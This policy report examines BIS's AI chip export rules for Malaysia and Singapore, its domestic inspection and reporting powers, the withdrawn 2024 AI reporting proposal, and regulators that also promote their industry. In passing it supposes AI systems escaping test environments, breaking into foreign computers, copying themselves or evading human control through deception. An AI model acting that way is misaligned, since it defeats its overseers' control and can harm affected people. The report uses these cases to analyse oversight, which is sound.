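| Limit on remote access and licenses for five countries | November 2026 | In force, with public comments open until January 19, 2027 |

The Affiliates Rule is the clearest case of a rule being changed in trade talks. The suspension is global, as K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains, so it also helped subsidiaries of listed companies with no connection to China. Governments outside the talks had no say in the rule or its suspension.

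The November rule is some evidence to the contrary. BIS announced it even though Trump was due to meet Xi at a summit in Shenzhen only days later, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to 'carefully' study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. But the White House and Treasury had pushed for the rule after the Megaspeed scandal, so an ally could conclude that scandals can change the rules as well as summits can. Either way, an allied government's sensible response to a new condition would be to promise compliance at once and put off spending money on it, so that it would lose nothing if the condition disappeared within a year.

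American companies would get better terms, if past practice is a guide. There is a security argument for exempting them from licensing in the five countries, because BIS can subpoena and fine an American parent company far more easily than a Malaysian one, and will learn from the monthly reports where the chips are. The exemption also helps American cloud companies win customers from local ones. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* predicted a "two-tier operating environment", with strict licensing for local operators and exemptions for Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

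Treating American and foreign companies equally matters more for a safety condition than for a rule about China. A company's nationality is some evidence of whether it will pass chips to a Chinese buyer, but very little evidence of whether an AI system running in its data center will escape its developers' limits. If BIS exempted American operators from safety conditions abroad, or let them file a form instead, other governments would have good reason to see the conditions as a way of promoting American cloud services, because the Commerce Department has a duty to promote exports.

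### Whether the leverage works anyway

A government can obey the bureau without trusting its motives. On this argument, Malaysia and Singapore want the chips and the United States decides who gets them, so it makes no difference whether Commerce is concerned about China, AI accidents or Microsoft's sales. The last few weeks have provided a good deal of evidence for this.

On November 10 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence" and no foreign government had formally asked. Three days later his ministry said it was checking whether chips had left the country and had cleared nobody. On November 18, two days after BIS released the rule, Johari said data centers should comply with it (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). After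 BIS listed Megaspeed and its affiliates, the government pledged to tell operators not to host, lease space to or serve the listed companies. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told Bloomberg on November 25, "We will comply," in an interview carried by The Straits Times as *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

Malaysia is also changing its own law. Since July 2025 it has required permits for American AI chips leaving the country. It now plans to make data centers disclose how much electricity they use and how many chips subject to US export controls they import. The US control list would therefore determine which chip imports companies must report to the Malaysian government. This helps BIS more than hiring a few extra inspectors would, because Malaysian officials can enter buildings in Malaysia.

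In an earlier example, American pressure led G42 to begin removing Huawei equipment and selling its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024.

Complying may not cost these countries much, which would make it easier. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the new rule could lower Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in its worst case, in which data centers are disrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction is delayed. The economy grew 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Some companies stand to lose far more than the country does. Investors feared that YTL Power's data center business was exposed to Megaspeed, and the company's shares lost an eighth of their value in the week the scandal broke.

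So far, however, compliance has consisted mostly of statements. Johari's ministry was to notify the 117 projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements, but later in November it was still waiting for clarification and had not issued a notice. It had no information from operators on their customers in China. The government expects to bring its data center bill to parliament in 2027, so the disclosure duties may well arrive after the February deadline. None of this looks like bad faith, since the same analyst pointed out that operators had never had to collect this information for the government and that most had signed confidentiality agreements.

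Singapore's experience suggests a more serious limit, which is that partner governments may get little help from US agencies. Its ministries said they don't condone companies using Singapore to get around other countries' export controls, and that they were seeking "trusted access" to chips for local companies. Its police began investigating Megaspeed on their own in February 2025. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said Singapore learned of BIS's interest in the company only around June, when BIS wanted to check its shipments, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. Singapore then asked for help verifying Megaspeed's declarations about its servers and got little. It complained more about the Justice Department and the FBI than about BIS, and Teo acknowledged that law enforcement agencies often have reasons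 to withhold information. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said his government had received no formal request about Megaspeed from Singapore or the United States.

This one-way arrangement can still work for chip controls, because BIS can cut off a buyer without explaining why and the host government can stop servers at its own ports. A safety condition would depend much more on information going both ways. If an AI system in Johor broke into computers in Singapore, the Malaysian operator, its customer, the model's developer and three governments would each know part of what had happened. Pressure can make a ministry promise to share what it knows, but an official who had sent Washington one report and heard nothing back, except perhaps that the operator had lost its license, would have less reason to report the next incident quickly.

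The February 17 deadline will give a first indication of how much of the promised compliance is real. Industry estimates put Malaysia's data center capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about half of it serving the Chinese market. If a tenth of that half powered advanced AI chips, at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling, it would support about 50,000 chips, nearly 70 times the threshold. Unless Chinese customers leave in large numbers before the deadline, BIS should receive many license applications from Malaysian operators. If it receives only a few and the chips stay in use, operators will have concluded that they can ignore the rule.

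## Safety duties for companies inside the United States

Inside the United States, BIS doesn't need a host government's permission to demand records or enter a building. It already uses its powers there for work that has little to do with exports. It escorts foreign inspectors through chemical plants, checks where the software in new cars comes from, and makes whole industries answer surveys. In January 2024 it made AI developers answer questions about safety and security, and that September it proposed asking such questions every quarter.

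### Inspectors at chemical and nuclear sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. Some of the chemicals needed to make them also go into pesticides, plastics or ink, so member countries must report on their civilian industries too. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague sends inspectors to check the reports. A 1998 law requires American companies to cooperate, and President Clinton delegated the reporting and inspection duties to Commerce in June 1999, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026*.

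A plant in Louisiana, for example, that makes a reportable amount of a listed chemical files a declaration with BIS each year, and the United States passes the information to the OPCW. When the OPCW picks the plant for a routine inspection, BIS officials escort the inspectors there and stay with them while they compare the plant's records and equipment with the declaration. The officials also help the company keep unrelated trade secrets out of view. If the owner refuses entry, the government can ask a judge for an administrative warrant, which doesn't require evidence of a crime.

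Under the US Additional Protocol, an agreement the United States signed with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1998, companies report certain nuclear activities, and IAEA inspectors can visit, accompanied by American officials. President Bush delegated this work to Commerce in February 2008. The United States already has nuclear weapons and can keep the IAEA away from activities of direct national security significance, so the visits mainly show other countries that American companies accept the same kind of scrutiny.

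In both systems international inspectors do the technical work, while BIS handles the paperwork and arranges access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) lists representing "U.S. industry and security interests" in arms control talks among the bureau's tasks, so the bureau that escorts the inspectors also represents the companies they inspect. This conflict does little harm when the inspectors do not report to BIS. AI has no equivalent of the OPCW, so BIS would have to judge the companies itself or find someone who could.

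Requested funding for treaty work has also fallen. The bureau's 2025 budget request included about $5.3 million for the chemical weapons treaty and $7.2 million for nonproliferation and treaty compliance. The 2026 request, from the next administration, lowered these amounts to $3.6 million and $5.5 million, more than a quarter less in total. BIS can't reduce the number of inspections to match, because the OPCW and the IAEA decide when to inspect.

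Outsiders cannot easily judge how well BIS does this work, because the law protects the business information that companies declare. But the system has lasted more than 25 years under presidents of both parties, much longer than any of the bureau's AI rules.

### Software in cars

The connected-vehicle rule covers the systems that link a car to outside networks and the software that lets it drive itself. Starting with model year 2027, carmakers can't use software for these systems if it has close enough ties to China or Russia. The ban on connected hardware starts with model year 2030. A manufacturer with such ties can't sell connected cars in the United States at all.

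Companies file declarations of conformity stating that their products comply. They can also ask BIS to authorize a transaction that the rule would otherwise ban, or to advise them whether the rule applies. BIS opened an online portal for these filings and requests in March 2025, two months after it issued the rule.

Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that several carmakers had decided to remove foreign adversaries' technology after talks with BIS. He didn't name them, but the claim is plausible, because a company that ignored the rule could have to withdraw a whole model. He also said the office running the rule was busy implementing it. One of Bloomberg's sources said that office had lost about half its staff, yet Kessler asked for no increase. He expected the work to become routine, after which BIS would consider similar rules for other sectors.

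Compliance with the rule depends on where a product came from and who controls its maker. A carmaker can determine both from its contracts, and BIS can ask the carmaker's suppliers for the same information. Compliance with an AI safety duty would depend on how a system behaves, which its developer may not know.

### Surveys and tariff requests

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government demand information from companies to find out whether American industry can support the national defense. BIS uses this power to run compulsory surveys on companies' staff, suppliers, finances, research and foreign competition. The answers are confidential unless the President decides that withholding them would harm the national defense.

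These surveys are thorough but slow. In October 2022 BIS sent the semiconductor industry a survey that Congress had called for in a law passed almost two years earlier. A typical study takes 24 to 36 months from the questionnaire to the final report. In its 2025 budget request, BIS proposed cutting almost $4 million from the contracts that support this work to stay within a spending cap, and planned smaller studies instead.

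Auditors have looked more closely at another of BIS's domestic jobs, handling American importers' requests to be excused from the steel and aluminum tariffs. BIS processed about 72,000 of these requests in fiscal 2023, nearly twice the number of export license applications. Decisions took 49 days on average if no other company objected and 86 days if one did. Between 2020 and 2023 GAO published three audits with six recommendations, including to reduce errors and backlogs, keep the public guidance up to date and check whether companies needed the relief they asked for.

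All six were still open in February 2025, when Trump abolished the process. Commerce then decided not to carry them out because they no longer applied. BIS had shown that it could handle a large volume of standard requests from American companies, but in more than four years it had not finished fixing the faults found in the first audit.

### The reporting rule proposed in 2024

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023 told Commerce to collect information from companies developing the most powerful models. BIS sent them a compulsory survey 88 days later, on January 26, 2024. Major developers and computing providers had answered by the time BIS proposed a permanent reporting system that September, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers and Cloud Computing*.

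The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would require a company to report if it used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, or planned to within six months. A company would also have to report if it had, or planned to acquire, a computing cluster with a theoretical top speed above 10^20 operations per second and very fast connections between its machines.

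The second threshold equals the computing power of about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, measured in 16-bit operations. Running at a third of its top speed, such a cluster would take about 35 days to reach the first threshold. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them in technology and well-resourced. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies, which is about two months of one person's work.

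A company above either threshold would email BIS every quarter to say what it was doing and what it planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct any incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. A company that no longer met the thresholds would have to confirm this for seven more quarters.

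The questions had to cover

- training activities, and how the company protected them against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they were protected;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model fail or do harm, and what the company had done about them;
- anything else relevant to safety, reliability or national security.

BIS was particularly interested in tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence events or copy itself. The order's definition of covered models also mentioned evading human control through deception. These capabilities are much closer to the dangers a safety condition would address than anything in the chip rules.

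But under a quarterly system, BIS could have been slow to learn of an accident. Suppose a developer answered the spring questions on May 15 and a model escaped its test environment the next day. The developer would send its next notice on July 15. If BIS replied with questions that day, the developer would have until August 14, 90 days after the escape, to answer them, and would report the escape only if the questions covered it.

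When it announced the proposal, BIS called the reports vital for making sure that AI would "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability." The proposal contained no such standards and would not have let BIS delay or stop a model that did badly in testing.

### The argument over the legal basis

BIS relied on the broad survey power in the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise," inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. BIS argued that makers of aircraft, missiles and intelligence equipment already used AI and would need the most powerful models to stay competitive. It said the government therefore had to know how many companies were building such models, whether the models were reliable enough for military use, and whether an enemy could steal or disable them.

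Critics of the order replied that Congress meant the act for managing defense supplies. A survey of missile parts suppliers measures what they can produce, whereas the AI proposal would have set up continuing supervision of companies that might never sell anything to the military. The questions about reliability and theft fit the defense purpose fairly well. The question about a model's ability to copy itself is harder to connect to industrial capacity, although BIS could answer that the armed forces need to know the dangers they may face. No court decided whether the act allowed this use.

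Another objection to the thresholds was that computing power, though easy to measure, is only a rough guide to danger, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from fewer operations. BIS planned to update the thresholds, which would require enough staff to notice when updates were due. It also planned to cover biological models in a separate survey starting at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold.

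The most practical objection was that the reports themselves would be a security risk. BIS acknowledged that they would be "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store them. A thief who obtained them could have learned where the most valuable models in the country were and how each company protected them. A report on a computing cluster could also reveal whose chips a company planned to buy, and it would go to the Commerce Department, which has owned part of Intel since 2025. In the same year as the proposal, BIS asked for money to replace licensing and investigation systems dating from 2006 and 2008. It warned that without the money it would continue to have "significant cybersecurity vulnerabilities."

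The proposal also reflected Commerce's duty to promote industry. One stated reason for collecting the reports was to let the government decide whether it needed to stimulate the development of powerful models. The same report could therefore have led officials to worry about a model or to look for ways to help its maker. In its 2026 budget, the Bureau of Industry and Security also cites the law containing the 1903 duty to foster commerce as basic authority for some of its activities.

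### What became of the proposal

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had promised in their platform to repeal it as a hindrance to innovation. BIS had not issued a final rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as a proposal.

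BIS had asked for $8.9 million and ten positions in fiscal 2025 to carry out the order, and told Congress that without them it would have to take resources from other work. But Congress kept the bureau at the previous year's funding level. The 2026 request contained no increase for AI reporting.

Seven of the ten positions were for a related plan to have American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any who trained large models. The seven were one policy writer, four investigation and compliance specialists and two intelligence researchers. The other three positions were in Export Administration, which would have received $5.6 million. Three salaries come to well under $1 million, so BIS probably meant to pay contractors for most of the work.

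The episode is good evidence that BIS can question AI developers. It got answers from the companies that mattered within months, using a legal power and a survey office it already had. However, there is no public evidence that anyone at BIS could have judged the quality of those answers.

### Who could judge the answers

When Export Administration made its 2026 request, it had 33 technical staff working on enforcement cases. They support about 150 criminal investigators, mainly by determining whether a product needed a license. Some of them may understand AI chips very well, but that knowledge doesn't help much in judging whether a developer properly tested its model for deception.

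If each set of quarterly answers took two weeks to read, about three specialists could read the reports from 15 companies. They would be hard to hire, though, because the 2025 request budgeted about $158,000 a year for a senior compliance specialist, and leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much.

Commerce already has staff who test AI models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center is part of another Commerce agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurements and technical standards and is not a regulator. The Biden administration set up the center as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after their release. Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and made it the industry's main contact in government for voluntary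 testing.

The center has expertise that BIS lacks, but it doesn't have BIS's legal powers. Both report to Lutnick, who could order them to work together at any time. The center could test the models while BIS made sure companies submitted them and pursued those that refused, much as the OPCW and BIS divide the work at a chemical plant.

But companies give the center access voluntarily. If its findings could lead to penalties, developers would have reason to show it less, unless a law required them to show everything. Commerce also gave the center a promotional task when Lutnick renamed it, asking it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The OPCW answers to its member countries, so an American official can't tell it to overlook a plant, but a Commerce Secretary who wanted a model released quickly would be in charge of both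 the people testing it and the people enforcing the test.

### Access, appeals and who can end a duty

BIS's options against an American company that refused to cooperate, and the company's options in response, would depend on the law used to impose the duty. The penalties in the table are the statutory amounts, before adjustment for inflation.

| Duty | Law | Maximum penalty | Where a company can appeal | How the duty could end |
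| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical inspections | 1998 law carrying out the treaty | $25,000 civil penalty for refusing an inspection | A hearing, then a federal court | Congress changes the law |
| Connected-vehicle rule | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | $250,000 or twice the transaction's value, if greater; more in criminal cases | Within BIS | BIS repeals the rule, or the President ends the emergency behind it |
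| AI reports proposed in 2024 | Defense Production Act | $10,000 fine and a year in prison for willful refusal | No appeal procedure in the proposed section | The President revoked the order |
| A condition on an export license | ECRA | $300,000 or twice the transaction's value, if greater; more in criminal cases | A hearing on penalties; the Under Secretary on license denials | BIS drops the condition |

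BIS has much better access to companies in the United States than to those abroad. The Defense Production Act lets officials inspect both premises and records. For AI, the records would matter more, because the evidence of an accident is in a developer's logs and internal messages. But the $10,000 fine for refusing is too small to deter a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, so the threat would be the prison term, which requires prosecutors to prove that a person refused willfully.

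ECRA has far stronger penalties, and BIS can pay informers who report violations. Employees are probably the most likely to report an accident that a company wants to hide. But ECRA's reach is limited. If an American company trains a model in Texas on chips it bought in the United States, and no controlled item or technology goes to a foreigner, there is no export and BIS has no license to attach a condition to. If the same company needed a license for a data center abroad, BIS could attach a condition to that license, but a developer with no such plans would not be covered.

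Appeals are the weakest point in the systems BIS runs on its own authority. The management office that houses the connected-vehicle program also decides appeals against the program's decisions. A developer that disagreed with BIS about whether its model was safe would want the appeal decided by someone with some technical knowledge and no stake in the first decision, but BIS has no such person for AI.

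The legal basis of each duty, shown in the last column of the table, helps explain why some have survived. The chemical inspections rest on a treaty and a statute, while the AI reports rested on one president's order. Whom a rule restricts also seems to matter. BIS issued the connected-vehicle rule and the AI Diffusion Rule in the same week of January 2025, and the new administration could easily have dropped either. It kept the car rule, which mainly shuts out Chinese suppliers, and dropped the chip rule, which limited American sales. Two cases don't prove a pattern, but a safety duty on American developers would be more like the chip rule.

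### The exemption from ordinary procedure

The Administrative Procedure Act requires most agencies to publish a proposed rule, take comments and explain the final decision, and it lets anyone the rule harms ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. ECRA exempts BIS from the act only for what BIS does under ECRA, so the exemption would apply to a safety condition on an export license but not to a reporting duty under another law.

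The exemption would be useful for rules about a technology that changes every few months. Within days of learning about a new kind of accident, BIS could require developers to report it, and it could change a threshold just as fast. Companies would have little chance of delaying the requirement in court. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected a Chinese textile maker's attempt to block its placement on the Entity List for its alleged use of forced labor. Because of the exemption, the company had to show that BIS had clearly exceeded its powers, which is much harder than showing that the decision was unreasonable.

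That case suggests courts would also give BIS considerable discretion to treat AI accidents as a foreign policy concern. A condition on an American company would be harder to defend, because the company could raise constitutional objections to orders about its conduct at home.

The same exemption would make a safety condition easy to abandon. Under ordinary procedure, an agency has to justify repealing a rule as well as making one. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the Reagan administration for scrapping a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without an adequate explanation. Nobody could bring a similar case over a safety condition under ECRA. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes how, in May 2025, officials were simply told not to enforce that rule, including its control on model weights.

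Ordinary procedure wouldn't solve this completely, since courts seldom force an agency to enforce an existing rule. But it would make repeal slower and more public, and it would give a developer deciding whether to build a permanent reporting team more reason to expect the duty to last.

BIS also loses information when it skips public comment. Developers know better than any official which of their records would reveal an accident, and their objections to a badly worded question show the bureau how to fix it. ECRA does not prevent BIS from asking for comments. BIS sought comments on the connected-vehicle rule before it settled the wording, and for the 2024 proposal it asked specifically about storage, thresholds and timing. The same bureau later put the Affiliates Rule into effect on a day's notice, so the amount of consultation under ECRA depends largely on who is in charge.

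## Regulators that also promoted their industry, and proposals to reform the bureau

BIS's leaders answer to the Secretary of Commerce, who must also promote exports, and many critics see this arrangement as the root cause of the bureau's failures. Governments have heard the same complaint about other regulators and have several times responded by splitting up the agency, with mixed results.

### Why one goal tends to win

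Every federal agency has several goals. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) uses economic research on incentives to predict which ones an agency will neglect.

Suppose a forest manager has to produce timber and protect owls, and her superiors reward results. They can count logs exactly but can only guess at the number of owls, and cutting more trees leaves fewer owls. She can be fairly sure that more timber will earn her credit, but extra work to protect owls may never show up in the figures, so she will cut too many trees. This bias arises only when the neglected goal is hard to measure and pursuing it interferes with a goal that is easy to measure.

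Biber argues that the bias appears even if the manager shares her superiors' aims, as long as they can't be sure she does and so reward what they can measure. The prediction therefore doesn't depend on lobbying or laziness.

Commerce meets both conditions. The government publishes the dollar value of exports every month, but nobody can count the chips that a refused license kept out of a Chinese military laboratory. Refusing a license also reduces exports. Companies strengthen the incentive to approve licenses, because Nvidia knows which sale it lost and can call the Secretary, while the people a refusal protected don't know that it protected them.

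A similar bias can arise within BIS. The bureau's leaders may talk so much about fines partly because penalties are easier to add up than the violations that good training prevents.

The theory doesn't fit everything BIS does. An agency that favored the measurable goal would approve licenses quickly, yet Under Secretary Kessler has reportedly held up many, including some for sales to allies. The theory also describes one official or agency with both goals, and BIS itself does little promotion. The bias should therefore be strongest in cases that reach the Secretary, such as those involving large chip buyers, and weak in a case about rifle scopes.

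### Evidence across federal agencies

In *Structured to Fail?*, a dissertation that became a book in 2017, public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan (2012) tested the common belief that agencies regulate worse when they also have another job. He began with three disasters that many people blamed on such agencies: the financial crisis, the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident.

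Carrigan's main data came from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which the White House budget office used to score nearly every federal program from 2002 to 2008. He matched the programs to agencies and compared how well the agencies met their goals. Agencies that combined regulation with other work did worse, even after he controlled for funding, political preferences and policy area.

He then tested the usual explanation, which is that employees with conflicting goals lose track of what they are supposed to do. He used a survey of how well federal employees understood the connection between their work and their agency's goals. Confusion accounted for part of the gap, but agencies that mixed regulation with other work still did worse after he controlled for it.

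Carrigan (2018) found in a later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, that agencies running more programs of any kind also perform worse. BIS handles tariff investigations, chemical inspections and car software as well as export licenses. If the number of programs is the problem, moving the whole bureau out of Commerce wouldn't solve it.

The scores are limited evidence. According to a review published by the Cato Institute, they measure how well a program met its goals, so a regulator could score well even if meeting those goals ruined an industry. The comparison is also between different agencies rather than one agency before and after a split, and Congress may combine functions where the work is already difficult.

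Carrigan doesn't conclude that governments should always separate the functions. Functions with conflicting goals can still involve overlapping work. An export licensing officer and a trade official may want different outcomes for a sale, but both need to know what the buyer does and who else could supply it. Separating the functions reduces the conflict but makes that knowledge harder to share.

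### Nuclear regulators in the United States and Japan

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to develop civilian nuclear power and to keep it safe. At hearings that began in 1972, engineers from government laboratories questioned whether the emergency cooling systems in new reactors would work, and some said that AEC managers had discouraged them from raising doubts. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. An independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety in January 1975, and another agency took over research and development.

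Regulators' behavior changed more slowly than their organization, partly because the AEC's safety staff moved to the NRC. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny concluded that traces of the promotional outlook remained and that the NRC cared more about licensing plants than about overall safety. The NRC then tightened its rules and inspections, and no American power reactor has melted down since. The accident seems to have changed the regulator more than the split did, although an agency still responsible for developing reactors might have reacted less strongly.

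Some promotion has since returned to nuclear regulation. A 2024 law required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the commissioners.

Japan kept the two functions together for much longer. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry. An inquiry in 2011 found that the agency had encouraged power companies to send supporters to public meetings about nuclear projects. A parliamentary commission later blamed the Fukushima accident of March 2011 on collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's owner.

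In September 2012 the agency was replaced by a Nuclear Regulation Authority, which has five independent commissioners and sits under the Environment Ministry. This is the clearest improvement among the four cases. The authority wrote stricter standards, including for tsunamis, and applied them to existing reactors. The first reactor restarted under those standards in August 2015. In 2024 the authority formally rejected a reactor for the first time, because of a possible active fault beneath it.

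But along with independence, the reform gave the regulator new standards and the power to apply them to old plants, and it followed a disaster that had turned much of the public against nuclear power. The effect of independence can't be separated from the effects of these other changes. METI has also regained some influence. By 2022 former METI officials held the top three posts in the authority's secretariat, and in 2023 parliament moved the limit on reactors' operating life into a law that METI administers.

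### Aviation and offshore drilling

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lost its duty to promote aviation but was not split up. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida and killed 110 people. Three months earlier, FAA staff had suggested that the airline might have to prove again that it was fit to fly, and critics blamed the agency's double role for its failure to act. That October Congress removed the promotion of air commerce from the agency's goals and made safety the highest priority.

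The change was incomplete. Biber still counts the FAA among agencies with two goals, because the U.S. Code continued to require its head to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics" as well as safety.

American airlines later went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash. Other wealthy countries' airlines also became much safer, so the new wording probably explains little of the improvement. It also didn't stop the FAA from relying heavily on Boeing's own employees to certify the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress pressured the FAA even without a promotion clause, pushing for more of that delegation in a law signed weeks before the first crash.

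The Interior Department's Minerals Management Service regulated offshore drilling, leased areas of the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of the revenue. About a month after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said the agency had "three distinct and conflicting missions" and announced that he would divide it. A new office took over revenue collection that October. A year later, the department put leasing and safety into separate bureaus.

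Carrigan's study of the agency found little sign that collecting money had weakened safety work, which cast doubt on part of the official diagnosis. The revenue staff worked mostly in Colorado and the offshore staff mostly in Louisiana. The conflict between leasing and safety was more serious, because the same part of the agency did both. But Interior had combined them in 1982 because the two agencies previously responsible hadn't coordinated. Carrigan attributes the agency's emphasis on drilling mainly to politicians and the public, who wanted more domestic oil.

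The split has produced no clear improvement that outsiders can measure. In 2016 GAO found that the new safety bureau had made little progress on long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. No comparable spill has happened since, but spills of that size are so rare that this is weak evidence of improvement. Both bureaus report to the Secretary who decides how much drilling to allow, much as BIS and the International Trade Administration both report to Lutnick.

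### Export control in allied trade ministries

Japan's trade ministry, METI, lost responsibility for nuclear safety in 2012 but still runs the country's export controls. Germany's export licensing office is part of its economy ministry. Britain's Department for Business and Trade issues licenses with advice from the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. If a trade ministry couldn't run export controls, these allies would have the same problem as the United States.

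All three arrangements have failed at some point. Japan's ministry missed the Toshiba Machine sale to the Soviet Union. In the late 1980s, a German company helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant. In Britain, a judge's inquiry reported in 1996 that ministers had relaxed restrictions on sales of machine tools to Iraq without telling Parliament. Japan raised its penalties and added staff, and Germany toughened its law and set up a separate export office under the economy ministry. Neither country moved its controls to another ministry.

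These examples weaken the claim that BIS must leave Commerce before it can improve. They give less support to the idea that the arrangement works well, because no one has comparable figures on how many goods leave each country in violation of its export controls.

In Germany, customs investigators under the finance ministry pursue export control violations. Britain leaves this to its tax and customs authority, and Japan to its police. A trade minister in these countries therefore has less control over an investigation of a favored company than Lutnick has over one by BIS agents.

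Allied ministries also face pressure from the United States to tighten their controls. American anger after the Toshiba affair pushed Japan to act, and in 2023 American officials pressed Japan to limit sales of chipmaking equipment. Chinese buyers still provided more than 40 percent of sales at Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of that equipment, for much of 2024. No foreign government presses BIS in the same way.

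### Proposals for BIS

Most proposals for changing BIS are older than the Megaspeed dispute.

| Proposal | Who proposed it | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An independent Office of Strategic Trade | Senators Garn, Proxmire and others, 1983 | Congress created a separate Under Secretary inside Commerce instead |
| One licensing agency for arms and dual-use items | Obama administration, 2010 | Congress passed no law to create it |
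| Rewards for informers | Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner, April 2025 | Introduced as a bill |
| One agency for export controls and sanctions | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, November 2025 | Recommended to Congress |
| Congressional review of chip sales | Representative Brian Mast, December 2025 | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026 |
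| Funding without an expiry date | House and Senate appropriators, 2026 | Part of both committees' 2027 spending bills |
| Faster decisions on the Entity List | Senators Marsha Blackburn and Mark Kelly, June 2026 | Introduced as S. 4840 |
| A decision on listings within 30 days | Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026 | Proposed as a bill |

### Moving the bureau

Moving BIS out of Commerce would require an act of Congress, because ECRA gives its powers to the Secretary of Commerce and the President's general authority to reorganize departments lapsed in 1984. A move would take the Entity List away from a Secretary accused of delaying it. It would also end the awkward arrangement in which one department regulates chip exports, owns part of Intel and selects projects for the American AI Exports Program.

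Moving the bureau would not add licensing officers or export control officers. Some experienced employees would probably leave, as often happens in reorganizations, and the bureau can't spare many.

Each possible new home also has a second goal of its own.

- **Treasury** runs financial sanctions, and Secretary Bessent wanted to list Megaspeed. But he also announced the extension of the truce with China. A bureau under him might have listed Megaspeed sooner and still left DeepSeek and the other flagged Chinese companies alone.
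- **State** already licenses arms exports, and its diplomats know the governments whose permission BIS needs for inspections. The same diplomats want to stay on good terms with those governments.
- **Defense** has the strongest interest in keeping technology from China. It buys enormous amounts from American manufacturers, however, and became the largest shareholder in the mining company MP Materials in 2025, so it isn't free of commercial interests. Malaysia might also be slower to let Pentagon officials into its data centers than Commerce officials.

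An independent agency would avoid these particular conflicts, but it would need a strong legal position to make up for the loss of a cabinet secretary.

The NRC's licensing of reactor and nuclear fuel exports is a test of what independence can do. In May 1980 its commissioners unanimously refused to approve a shipment of uranium fuel to India. President Carter overruled them the next month, as the law allowed. The House voted to stop the shipment, but the Senate let it go ahead by two votes. The NRC's refusal didn't stop the export, but Carter had to take public responsibility for the decision and Congress had to vote on it. In the Megaspeed case, by contrast, the public still doesn't know who decided to wait.

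A president today would have more control over an independent agency than Carter had. An executive order from February 2025 requires independent agencies to send their significant rules to the White House for review. Trump's dismissal of the NRC commissioner suggests that he would remove the head of an export control agency who obstructed him.

The commission's 2025 proposal would combine BIS with Treasury's sanctions office and similar offices in State and Defense. Unlike simply moving BIS, this could fix the scattering of information among departments that GAO criticized. It would also remove a check on licensing. Defense can now object when BIS wants to approve a license, and Energy can object when both miss a nuclear risk. If the officials who object all worked for one boss, that boss could settle disputes before anyone outside the combined agency heard of them.

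### Votes that bind Commerce

Biber describes two ways for one agency to correct another's bias. It can comment on the other's decisions, like a lobbyist, or it can have the power to block them, like a regulator. Commenting takes few resources but is easy to ignore. Blocking power is more effective but leads to more delay and disputes.

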